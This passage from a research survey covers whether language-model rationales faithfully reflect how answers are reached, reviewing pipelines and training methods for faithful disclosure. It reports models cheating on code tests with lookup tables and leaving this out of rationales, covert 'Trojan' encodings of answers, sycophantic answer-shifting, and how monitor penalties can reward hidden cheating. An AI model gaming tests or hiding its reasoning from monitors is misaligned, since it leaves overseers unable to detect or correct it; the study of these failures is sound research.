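| No rationales | sentence pair | 91.49% | 79.29% |
| Strict pipeline | one rationale | 86.22% | 56.11% |
| NILE-PH | three rationales | 88.11% | 61.33% |
| NILE | sentence pair and three rationales | 90.91% | 72.94% |

Writing a rationale for each possible label recovered about 2 of the 5 points that the strict pipeline lost on SNLI. Most of the rest came back when the answering model could also see the original sentences. On unfamiliar text, the strict versions lost 18 to 23 points and NILE lost about 6, so results on familiar data can greatly understate how much accuracy drops when the model must answer from the rationale alone.

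When the answering model is also given the sentences, it may stop using what the rationales say. Kumar and Talukdar identified one way this could happen. The model scores each rationale alongside the sentence pair, and e-SNLI rationales for different labels have recognisably different forms. The model could identify an argument for entailment from its form alone, then predict from the sentences whether entailment was correct, without using the argument's content.

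Kumar and Talukdar tested whether their system was ignoring the rationales and answering from the sentences by replacing each rationale with one for the same label from an unrelated item. The accuracy of one version, trained without any protection against this shortcut, fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so it was answering almost entirely from the sentences. They then added training examples in which the correct rationale had to score higher than unrelated rationales for the same label. The resulting system's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3% in the test, close to chance for three labels.

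The repair barely reduced accuracy on SNLI and reduced it by between 2 and 3 points on MNLI. A more common test, deleting the sentences and keeping the rationales, would have made the wrong system look more reliant on its rationales. When Kumar and Talukdar ran this test, the unprotected version still got 69.4% right and the repaired one only 46.1%. They acknowledge that their training targets one shortcut and may leave others.

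### Penalising confidence without a good rationale

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) also generates a rationale for every option and shows the question to the answering model. The rationales come from GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model prompted with seven worked examples per dataset and given no further training. The answering model, T5-Base, is about a hundredth of that size.

In addition to the usual loss, T5 has a second loss for corrupted rationales. The training procedure either hides the rationale or replaces 30% of its tokens with random ones, and then penalises T5 for being too confident. The target probability for each option is

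target = (1 − ε) · (1 if the option is correct, otherwise 0) + ε / (number of options)

With five options and ε at 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, the target is 0.6 for the correct option and 0.1 for each of the others. The loss is the sum of −target · log p over the options. If T5 still gives the correct option 0.96 and the others 0.01 each when the rationale is missing, its loss is 1.87. If its confidence drops to match the target, its loss is 1.23.

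On CommonsenseQA, this produced a real accuracy gain. The last column shows how much the rationales helped an observer to predict the system's answers.

| System | Accuracy | Accuracy gain | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 without rationales | 58.68% | – | – |
| T5 trained on GPT-NeoX's outputs, rationale first | 51.97% | −6.71 | 11.30 |
| T5 trained on GPT-NeoX's outputs, answer first | 55.77% | −2.91 | 6.86 |
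| NILE | 57.60% | −1.08 | 18.23 |
| PINTO's pipeline with ordinary training | 59.48% | +0.80 | 18.75 |
| PINTO | 61.67% | +2.99 | 24.22 |

PINTO also gained between 2.2 and 3.0 points on three other datasets. The comparison isn't quite even, because PINTO needs the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX for every new question, while the system without rationales uses only T5. But GPT-NeoX got only 38.41% right when it wrote a chain of thought and answered by itself, so PINTO was not simply copying its answers.

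It is much less clear how far PINTO's answers depend on its rationales. Wang and colleagues replaced each question with a random one, generated rationales for the new question and the old options, and gave T5 those rationales with the original question. PINTO's accuracy fell by 2.62 points, compared with 0.88 for the same pipeline with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues present the larger drop as evidence of greater faithfulness. But PINTO still got about 59% of the questions right with rationales written for other questions, slightly more than T5 got right with none. Some of those rationales may have contained useful facts about the options, and changes from right to wrong answers may have been partly offset by changes from wrong to right. Even so, most of PINTO's accuracy seems to come from the direct path from question to answer.

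The loss helps explain this because its target for a corrupted rationale still gives the correct option the highest probability, so T5 can match it by choosing the same answer with less confidence. FRODO's counterfactual loss is stricter because it requires a different answer when the rationale supports one, but FRODO leaves the question visible too.

Readers see only the argument for the chosen option, as in Hase and colleagues' ST-RA design. If T5 chose "have fun" because the argument for "indigestion" was weak, or because of a word in the question, the argument for "have fun" would look the same.

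### Rationales that a program executes

Some later designs block the direct path by having something other than the language model produce the answer. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes one of them, *Faithful Chain-of-Thought* by Lyu and colleagues (2023). A language model translates the question into a chain of formal steps, and a conventional program executes them. Depending on the task, the program can be a Python interpreter, a logic engine or a planner.

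In Lanham and colleagues' television question, for example, the rationale would contain the line 0.24 × 0.3, and Python would return 0.072. If someone changed 0.24 to 0.20, Python would return 0.06 every time. Unlike the language model in their experiment, a Python interpreter can't depart from the text. Python's symbols also have fixed meanings, so the answer can't depend on a private meaning that the model gives to ordinary words.

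A pipeline that uses a solver to derive the answer can lose accuracy when it translates the question into formal statements. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* gives an example in which a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. Anyone would conclude that Harry gained knowledge, but the solver returns "uncertain" because the translation never stated that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book. Wiegreffe and colleagues found the same weakness in human rationales, which also leave out what a reader can fill in. A solver can't fill in these facts, so it misses answers that a language model with access to the question would get right. Anyone who reads the formal version can at least see which facts are missing.

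*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists two further problems. A small mistake in translation can change the result completely, and the solver's search can grow exponentially with the complexity of the problem. A system called LINC reduces the effect of random translation mistakes by translating the question several times and taking the most common answer. This weakens the explanation, because the final answer then depends on a vote rather than on any single translation.

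*Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic problems, describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition matters more for accuracy than for causal faithfulness. If the formulation is wrong, the solver's answer still follows from it, but answers a different problem. Someone who finds the formal steps valid may still be misled if they don't compare them with the original question.

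More recent work has made the strict design more flexible. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) has a language model write a restricted logical program, which a solver checks for consistency. When the translation contains errors, or the question doesn't have a unique answer, the method relaxes the logic and looks for the point where the chain breaks. It can also turn the formal chain back into ordinary prose, which is easier to read, but the solver's guarantee doesn't cover this newly generated text.

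All these systems work only on problems that a formal language can express. Arithmetic, planning and logic puzzles fit, but it would be hard to write a program that derives why people eat hamburgers with their friends.

### Learning to answer without the question

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) kept the rationale in ordinary language and trained the model to work within the restriction. The same model writes a rationale of 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the task, and then has to answer from the rationale alone, with the question removed. In probability theory, a "Markovian" process is one whose next step depends only on its current state, which here is the rationale.

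The training uses reinforcement learning, with a frozen copy of the original model for comparison:

reward = ln p(correct answer given the new rationale) − ln p₀(correct answer given the frozen model's rationale)

If the model in training gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60 after reading its own rationale, and the frozen copy gives it 0.15 after reading its own, the reward is ln(0.60/0.15), or 1.39. The model is therefore trained on whether its text leads to the correct answer, unlike the explaining model in Wiegreffe and colleagues' pipeline. Training also penalizes the model for writing too differently from the frozen copy, which makes a hidden code less likely.

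For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second version that could still see the question while answering. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Before training | Answers from rationale alone | Answers from question and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
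| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Closing the direct path lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, far less than it did for the T5 pipeline on CoS-E. The differences on ARC, SVAMP and addition are within the margin of error. On GSM8K, two simpler ways of training the strict version reached 61.6% and 62.2%, so much of the 6-point loss there may be due to the training algorithm. MMLU is the clear exception, with a loss of 13 points, and the simpler methods did even worse there.

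The starting point for these figures is an untrained model, not one trained on answers alone, so they do not measure the accuracy gain as defined above. The untrained model also did badly for causes that have little to do with reasoning. It often filled its limited space with general advice, such as adding numbers in groups, and then had to answer without seeing the question. Its 21.4% on MMLU is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The comparison between the last two columns is much more informative, and shows that a model can learn to put nearly everything it needs into a short text, at least on most of these tasks. The method doesn't work equally well for every model. Qwen3-4B rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on addition.

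The strict version depended more on its rationales. When Viteri and colleagues deleted or replaced parts of them, it lost 25 points more than the comparison model on ARC, 11 more on SVAMP and about 5 more on GSM8K. It lost slightly less on addition, where both versions needed every digit of the written sums.

### What "by construction" guarantees

All the strict designs guarantee that the final stage uses only the rationale, but they guarantee nothing about how the system wrote or selected that rationale. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this about FRESH, which can show which words the classifier received but not why the system selected them.

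Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, turned this gap into a general objection. The stage that selects the words has read the whole input, so it may determine the answer itself and use the selection only to pass that answer on. In an extreme case, which they call a *Trojan explanation*, the selecting model could mark words near the start of a review when it predicts a positive rating and words near the end when it predicts a negative one. The classifier could then infer the rating from the position of the words and ignore their meaning. The selected words would still be its only input, so the system would count as faithful by the usual definition.

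To see whether this was possible in practice, they trained another network to predict each system's decisions from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, with the words themselves removed. For film reviews, the network was right 69% of the time with Lei and colleagues' method and 54% with FRESH, compared with 50% for guessing. For news topics, it was right 41% and 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In a second test, they counted punctuation marks, capital letters and words. These counts predicted the decisions better when taken from the selected text than from the full text.

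Jacovi and Goldberg say this shows only that the classifiers could have used such signals, not that they did. The patterns may also arise because favourable and unfavourable reviews state their verdicts in different places. FRESH's patterns revealed less than those of Lei and colleagues' method on both tasks, as one would expect if training the two networks together gave them more opportunity to develop a shared code.

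A second case in the paper, which needs no code, involves an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A selecting model could base its verdict on the word "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", which would lead the classifier to the same verdict. A reader would then think that the complaint about the film's length had decided the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that developers use such extracts to tell whether a system looked at the wrong part of a text or misjudged the right part. With this extract, they would look for the fault in the wrong place.

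With free text, encoding an answer is even easier. Kumar and Talukdar object that the second model in Camburu and colleagues' strict pipeline may need only to recognise the type of sentence that people write for each label. The results for rationales written after an answer fit this account, since those rationales conveyed nearly all of the answers they were written to defend. NILE-PH writes a rationale for each of the three labels, which makes it harder to encode a single answer, but a model could still signal one answer by writing a more fluent rationale for it.

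The solver designs have the same gap. A language model that has already guessed 7.2% could write a program that sets the answer to 7.2%, or one whose steps it chose because they produce that number. Python would run either one correctly. Because the formal steps can be checked, a bad derivation is easier to catch, but a valid one may still have come after the guess.

Viteri and colleagues make the best case that their rationales contain more than the answer. They found that other models, including the much older and weaker GPT-2, became better at predicting GSM8K answers from Llama's rationales as training progressed. They argue that GPT-2 couldn't decode a sophisticated hidden message, so the rationales must contain reasoning in ordinary language. This is good evidence against a secret code, but the rationales could still help other models by stating the answer openly. One rationale printed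 in the paper, for a sum of 15 numbers, includes "The answer is 761", which any model could copy.

A second argument applies to hard problems. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to finish a long calculation while it reads the question. It would then have to do the calculation in the rationale. This is convincing for a sum of 15 numbers, where the trained model writes out every running total, but less so for a question the model can answer at once.

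The ARC results give some reason for doubt. Cutting text from the start of the rationale lowered the strict model's score by 44 points more than the comparison model's, while cutting from the end lowered it by only 7 more. This could be because the rationales often give the answer first and the support afterwards, or because they begin by restating the parts of the question that the model needs. Viteri and colleagues claim only that the rationale is sufficient for the answer. They say that the model could in principle work out an answer while reading and then write a post-hoc rationale.

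Jacovi and Goldberg propose *predict-select-verify*, in which the extract no longer comes before the decision. A model first answers from the full input. Another component then selects words that support this answer, and the model must give the same answer from those words alone. Accuracy can't fall, because the original model still decides from the full input. The extract is openly post-hoc, and a reader can treat it as sufficient for the model to produce its answer without assuming that the answer came from those words.

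## Can a model be trained to give more faithful rationales?

When training rewards only correct answers, any gain in faithfulness is accidental, so some researchers now train for faithfulness directly. Some try to make the answer depend on the rationale, which would give causal faithfulness. Others try to make the model state in its rationale what drove the answer, which is a form of explanatory faithfulness. Achieving either kind doesn't guarantee the other.

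### Making the answer follow the rationale

FRODO's answering model learned to change its answer when the rationale supported a different one. A year earlier, *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had used the same kind of loss to train a single model that writes its rationale before its answer. For each question, GPT-NeoX wrote one rationale for the correct answer and another for a wrong one. The model, a T5 with three billion parameters, then learned to give whichever answer the rationale supported.

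To make GPT-NeoX's rationales specific to an answer, the researchers favoured tokens that were more probable when the prompt contained that answer than when it contained a different one. For a question about whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the model wrote with ordinary generation that the back is not a fruit, and with the adjusted method that the spine supports the body.

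On four sets of questions, the resulting model was about as accurate as the other T5 models in the study, and its rationales helped a simulator more. All those models had also learned from rationales, so the result shows that the extra loss barely reduced accuracy, but not that the model was more accurate than one trained on answers alone. A model trained on human rationales was slightly more accurate, but its answers depended little on the rationales it wrote. Replacing half the tokens in its rationales with random ones lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA by only 1.1 points. Larger models were more accurate and less faithful, probably because they could answer more questions without a rationale.

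During training, a keyword marked each item as either ordinary or paired with a rationale for a wrong answer, so the model might have learned to follow the rationale only when it saw the keyword for the second kind. The damage test suggests otherwise, because Wang and colleagues found that models trained with the extra loss were more sensitive to damaged rationales and gained more from improved ones.

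### Measuring how much goes through the rationale

Jia and colleagues wanted a method that didn't require a second rationale for every question. They started by turning their three conditions for a faithful rationale into quantities, which they call sufficiency, *completeness* (the rationale includes everything in the question that bears on the answer) and *necessity* (the model uses the rationale).

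sufficiency: H(O given R)

completeness: KL[ p(O given I, R) ‖ p(O given R) ]

necessity: KL[ p(O given I, R) ‖ p(O given I) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A separate reference model reads the rationale alone and gives each possible answer a probability. If it gives one of four answers 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17, using natural logarithms. If it gives all four 0.25, the entropy is 1.39, and the rationale has given it no information about the answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The researchers obtain the probabilities by stopping the answer tokens from attending to the question or to the rationale.

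Suppose a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.90 with the full input, 0.85 with the question hidden, and 0.50 with the rationale hidden. The divergence is 0.01 for completeness and 0.37 for necessity. Both are good results, since hiding the question changed the prediction little and hiding the rationale changed it a lot.

These divergences were unreliable. The necessity measure conflicted with disclosure rates for Qwen3-8B and the distilled R1 model, and the completeness measure became erratic when a model was almost certain of its answers, as models often are after reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients. For each token t, g(t) is the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to that token's embedding.

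question share = (sum of g over question tokens) / (sum of g over all tokens)

rationale share = (sum of g over rationale tokens) / (sum of g over all tokens)

If the sums are 2 for the question, 6 for the rationale and 2 for the answer, the question's share is 0.2 and the rationale's is 0.6. A faithful model should have a low question share and a high rationale share. Because these are sums, a longer rationale could have a higher share simply by having more tokens. The gradients also describe only the effect of tiny changes. Jia and colleagues call all their measures diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

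### Learning through the rationale

In the reinforcement learning they used, a model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and an update makes the better ones more probable. Jia and colleagues changed only the update. They tried four versions:

- The *update mask* stops answer tokens from attending to the question while the model computes its loss. This creates a mismatch, because the model can see the question when it writes its answers.
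- The *gradient mask* leaves the question visible but blocks the learning signal that would pass along the same attention links.
- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the question in a direction that makes the task harder, which discourages reliance on it.
- *CoT Gradient* restricts which token positions can change the model's weights.

CoT Gradient works as follows:

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer with the question in full view, and receives the usual reward.
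2. During the update, the network processes the whole text again. Each linear layer applies the same weights W to the internal state at every token position. Ordinary training adds up the changes to W that all the positions call for.
3. CoT Gradient marks the rationale positions with m = 1 and all others with m = 0, then computes the layer's output as Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) · sg(W) + b.
4. The weights change only in response to the first term.

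Here X contains the internal states, ⊙ selects positions, b is a constant, and sg ("stop gradient") makes training treat the weights as fixed. Both terms use the same values of W, so the output is the same as in ordinary training.

If a model has a single weight of 2 and its internal states are 1 for the question, 3 for the rationale and 2 for the answer, both methods multiply each state by the weight and produce outputs of 2, 6 and 4. If the loss changes by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 per unit of those outputs, the ordinary gradient is 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4, or 1.9. CoT Gradient keeps only the rationale's term, 0.6.

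The training signal from errors in the answer still reaches the rationale positions through attention, so the model learns to write and process rationales in ways that support good answers. The signal does not directly train a shortcut at the question and answer positions. But the model uses the same weights at every position and still has access to the question when it answers. CoT Gradient therefore discourages the model from answering directly from the question but, unlike the strict pipelines, does not prevent it.

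### What the restricted updates changed

In one experiment, Gemma-3-1B learned arithmetic from problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Copying the guess would therefore score about 75%, and ordinary training pushed the model towards doing so, mostly without mentioning it. All four versions of the update made the guessed number appear in more rationales. This is weak evidence of disclosure, because the guess was usually correct, so a model that worked out the answer itself would usually write the same number.

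A causal test gives better evidence. Jia and colleagues changed the guess in the question and, separately, in the rationale, then compared how much each change affected the answer. Under ordinary training, the question's effect increasingly outweighed the rationale's. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the rationale affected the answer about as much as the question did, or more.

Another experiment trained Gemma-3-4B to repair programs, rewarding it when they passed a set of visible tests. The model learned to cheat by using a lookup table of the expected outputs. Under every training method, it passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones. After ordinary training, the table almost never appeared in the model's rationales. It appeared much more often with CoT Gradient, FACT and the update mask, but not with the gradient mask. A larger Gemma model gave similar results.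 Someone checking these rationales could catch the cheating, though the text didn't necessarily describe it as cheating. In a printed example, the rationale lists some faults in the program, introduces "a corrected version" and then gives the table.

The last experiment tested a kind of hint that was absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DAPO-Math, a set of mathematics problems, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy without hints, and the model followed wrong hints about as often under both methods. Among answers that followed a hint, the share whose rationales revealed it fell over the course of ordinary training, whether the researchers counted explicit acknowledgements or implicit signs. Under CoT Gradient, the explicit rate held steady and the implicit rate reached about 90%.

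The implicit rate may overstate the method's benefit. In the arithmetic experiment, it counted any rationale that contained the hinted value. If it did the same here, a model that followed a wrong hint would be counted just for stating its conclusion before its answer. The explicit rate is more convincing, but it shows only that CoT Gradient prevented a decline, not that it made the model more open than before. The two masks were too computationally demanding to run at this scale.

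### Rewarding disclosure

None of these updates rewards the model for disclosing an influence, but the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* does. It builds on Hase and colleagues' earlier multi-agent game, which also based the reward on a simulator's predictions. In the newer method, the simulator has to predict the model's answer to a different question.

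In the main setting, a question contains a cue, such as a professor's suggested answer, and the altered question omits it. The simulator reads the original question, the rationale and the answer, then predicts what the model would answer without the cue. A rationale counts as faithful if the prediction is right. A second prediction, made without the rationale, shows whether the rationale made the difference, and training gives extra weight to rationales that did. A model therefore does best by correctly saying whether the cue changed its answer, and it can do this while still following the cue.

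A model that never admits an influence gives ordinary reinforcement learning little to reward. Hase and Potts solve this by having an untrained copy of the model rewrite each misleading rationale so that it states the influence, with up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator. The training loss then raises the probability of the faithful text and lowers that of the original:

loss = −w · log p(faithful text) − 0.4 · w · log(1 − p(unfaithful text))

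Here w is the weight of the example. In one comparison, training with rewritten rationales reached a score of 78% in two hours. Reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to reach that score. It also lengthened the average rationale from 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed the length.

The score is the *G-mean*, the square root of Xiong and colleagues' measure, sensitivity times specificity. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it rose by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On SNLI, the simulator detected 87% of real influences, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Predictions made without the rationale hardly improved, so the gain came from what the model wrote. Accuracy usually fell by only one or two points.

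In one published example, a woman ate the doughnut her husband had been saving, and the user asks whether this was morally unacceptable, adding that they think it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no, with a rationale that noted the user's opinion but cited moral standards as the basis for the judgment. It answered yes when the opinion was removed. After training, it still answered no when given the opinion, but its rationale first argued for yes and then included the sentence "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". A reader of the new rationale would correctly predict that the model answers yes without the user's opinion.

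Asking for faithful rationales helped less than training. The best prompt, which described the simulation test, raised Qwen3-235B's score by about 11 points, while training raised it by about 36. Hase and Potts's training method also did better than *verbalisation fine-tuning*, which Turpin, Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2025. Verbalisation fine-tuning takes rationales in which a monitor failed to detect a cue's influence, rewrites them to mention that influence, and fine-tunes the model on the results. In Hase and Potts's comparison, it raised the G-mean by 5 points, while their method raised it by 27. Their method also produced fewer false alarms, as one would expect from a reward that penalises false admissions.

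### Where disclosure training stops working

The gains were much smaller when a language model wrote the altered questions, for example by replacing one kind of mixture with another or "most" with "least". Simulator accuracy on SNLI rose by 2 points, but partly because answers became easier to predict. The rationale's own contribution rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3.0 on one set of ethical questions. On another set of ethical questions and on legal ones, the whole improvement came from more predictable answers. There was no improvement on MMLU.

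A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests a reason. They moved the cue from the original question to the altered one, so the model had to explain in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen and could only guess at. Part of the shortfall may arise because no rationale can anticipate every change someone might make to a question. But a model that had learned to state the grounds for its answers in general should still have improved more than this.

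Training also worked poorly for cues against an answer. Some questions included a comment calling one option incorrect, and these comments changed 18% of Qwen3-235B's answers. Training on such cues raised the model's score on new questions only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. The model fitted the training examples perfectly, so it had probably memorised when to report a cue's influence without learning to recognise that influence. Hase and Potts suggest that language models' long-standing difficulty with negation may be the cause, but they did not test this.

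### Detecting an influence and stating it

A model might fail to disclose an influence because it can't detect it or has no incentive to mention it. Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on detection and disclosure separately. They inserted random words or hints, such as a teacher's opinion, and recorded whether each insertion changed the answer. In each dataset, the insertion changed the answer in half the examples.

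Supervised training taught the models to judge, yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer. For random words, the correlation between their judgments and the actual effect rose from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. This skill did not carry over to their prose explanations, in which they often wrote that the word had not affected their decision.

Reinforcement learning trained disclosure directly. The model received its answer and wrote an explanation, with a simple reward:

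reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer, or if neither is true; otherwise 0

On balanced data, always mentioning the insertion and never mentioning it both earn an average of 0.5. Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention, rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on random words, and to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen on hints. If both kinds of error were equally common, 0.664 would mean the explanation was right about the insertion 83% of the time. In use, influential insertions would probably be rarer than in the training data. If only 10% were influential, the same error rates would give a Phi-CCT of about 0.47.

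The scores carried over to new datasets, where the highest was 0.691, but barely to the other kind of insertion. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on random words, and Qwen showed no such effect. The models had probably learned mostly what to look for in one type of insertion. Cheah and colleagues report the same hint scores, 0.664 and 0.607, under supervised training too, although that method measures yes/no predictions instead of explanations, so one pair may be a copying error. The results for random words differ between the methods and don't raise this doubt.

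### When the model changes during training

Cheah and colleagues point out a more serious limitation. They identified the influential insertions only once, using the original model, and didn't update them as training changed it. Suppose adding "secretly" to a story changed the original model's answer, but the trained model gives the same answer with or without the word. The reward still favours an explanation that attributes the answer to "secretly", even though the word no longer affects it.

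The gains could therefore come partly from the model changing its decisions to fit the old labels, rather than describing its decisions better. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how much the decisions changed. According to their main text, the evaluation uses the trained model's current answers, but according to their limitations section, it uses the original model's. If the limitations section is right, a score of 0.664 shows that the explanations match the original model's behaviour, but it may be little evidence that they match the trained model's.

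The results in *Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggest that labels computed once might still work if the model's decisions don't change too much. In a controlled test, Qwen3-8B learned to explain its answers to hinted MMLU questions from labels that agreed with its current behaviour a fixed share of the time. When at least 70% of the labels agreed, its explanations matched its current behaviour better than the original model's. At 60% or less, they no longer matched either. The threshold comes from one model on one task, so Cheah and colleagues would need to measure the drift in their own models to know whether they were above or below it.

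### Learning from unplanned behaviour

Most of this training uses cues that the experimenters inserted, whereas a user is more likely to ask about behaviour that nobody planned. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built CHIVE to find the causes of such behaviour. It samples a model's responses to many prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second model picks out an unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes by editing the prompt and sampling again. A judge then reviews the experiments.

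One short program has a function that returns a random whole number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B described the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. Most of these errors were caused by the inputs' misleading names, "max" and "min". When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model had to predict from one of its own transcripts whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. The correct label was yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and no if the change was at most 15 points. Both models improved on new investigations, including some with prompts from another source. They also became better at predicting whether removing a hint would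 change their answer, although their training had not targeted hints.

Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The larger model became better at saying whether a hint had caused its answer (accuracy rose from 59% to 68%), but the smaller one did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The training material may have contributed, since Karvonen and colleagues expected many of the written explanations to be partly incorrect, and these couldn't be checked against measured outcomes as the edits could. As in Cheah and colleagues' study, a model that could predict an influence didn't necessarily explain it well.

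The models had probably learned what usually influences a language model's behaviour, so their improved predictions don't show that they used information about their own internal processes. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits about as well from reading the same transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, and each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. General knowledge of this kind can still make an explanation accurate, but it gives a reader no reason to trust a model's account of itself over a well-informed outsider's. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses CHIVE data to train an observer, which reads a conversation and one of the model's responses and predicts how often the behaviour would occur after an edit.

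### Does improving one measure improve the others?

FaithMATE, a method from Sun and colleagues, samples several rationales for each question and trains the model to prefer the one that scores highest on a chosen faithfulness test to the one that scores lowest. If this training made rationales more faithful in general, better scores on one test should bring better scores on others. In their experiments, this happened only about two thirds of the time for tests that alter the text.

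Training models to respond to mistakes inserted in their rationales made them less stable under paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases. A model that becomes sensitive to every change in its rationale will also react to harmless rewording. Combining models trained for different tests made this trade-off worse. One combination raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for shortened rationales from 0.12 to 0.38, but its answers changed more under paraphrasing than the original model's did.

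Training for Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test carried over more reliably. Sun and colleagues suggest that this training rewards rationales grounded in facts the model uses. The average gains were small, at 0.020 with preference training and 0.013 with fine-tuning on only the best rationales, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1. They did not come at the expense of accuracy, which rose by 6 to 8 points on OpenBookQA and hardly changed on LogiQA.

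The improvement was often in how well the rationale fit the answer. Asked about improving health, Qwen2.5-7B originally chose a spa trip but gave the rationale that it might not improve health. After training, it chose the spa trip again, with the rationale that rest is good for health. The new rationale is more coherent, but the model could just as easily have produced it to justify an answer it had already chosen.

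Sun and colleagues left out the hint test because its results depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. So their experiments can't show whether training an answer to depend on its rationale also improves disclosure. Jia and colleagues' code-repair results are some evidence that it can, because more of the rationales revealed the lookup table even though the updates never rewarded disclosure.

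### Training a text that overseers read

People and monitoring systems read rationales to catch bad behaviour, and training on the rationales could make them less useful for this. Suppose a coding model gets a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and loses 0.5 if a monitor sees cheating in its rationale. If it can honestly repair a third of the programs, its average reward is 0.33 for honest work, 0.5 for open cheating and 1 for hidden cheating. The model gets the most reward by cheating and leaving it out of the rationale, so a penalty meant to stop cheating would instead make the rationales look better and the cheating harder to detect.

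Whether this happens should depend on how the rewards interact. Jia and colleagues cite Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) among studies of when training on a chain of thought helps or harms monitoring. The paper's title is a question about when such training is safe, and it names three cases, "aligned", "orthogonal" and "in-conflict". In the coding example, the rewards conflict because cheating brings the highest reward for the answer, while revealing it lowers the reward for the rationale. A reward for writing in complete sentences would have little effect on whether the model cheats. A reward for showing the steps of a hard calculation could improve the answer and help the reader.

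The methods in this section mostly avoid the conflict. Jia and colleagues add no reward for the text, and Hase and Potts reward a model for reporting that it followed a cue without penalising it for following one. But a model can also satisfy such a reward by changing its behaviour. Hase and Potts found that giving too much weight to helpful rationales could make the model follow cues more often, because a rationale can help the simulator most when a cue has changed the answer. They chose a weight that kept the rate roughly constant. Cheah and colleagues' models adapted differently, writing shorter explanations, especially when they judged an insertion to have had no influence. Shorter explanations carry less risk of a false mention but give readers less of the context.

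All the disclosure rewards also need an experiment that shows what influenced the answer, such as removing the cue and asking again. Karvonen and colleagues point out that self-explanations are most valuable where no other method can check them, for example when someone suspects that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Developers can't directly reward true disclosures in such cases, so they have to hope that honesty learned on checkable influences carries over. That transfer has been limited so far, with weak results on general questions, negative cues and unfamiliar insertions.

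## When can a reader trust a stated rationale?

Training has made rationales more faithful in some respects, but a reader who has only the text can't tell whether a given rationale is faithful. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to use the rationale for.

### Four uses of one rationale

Suppose a clinic uses a model to decide which patients with chest pain need further heart tests. One patient, a 45-year-old woman, wrote on her intake form that she thinks the pain is only stress. The model recommends no further tests. Its rationale is that the pain is not typical of angina, that her resting ECG, blood pressure and cholesterol are normal, and that she is under 50.

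A cardiologist who wants to know whether the recommendation is right can compare the findings in this argument with the patient's record and ask whether they justify sending her home. The argument doesn't have to be faithful for this check to work, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Even if the model based its decision on the patient's remark about stress and wrote the medical argument afterwards, that wouldn't affect whether the argument is sound.

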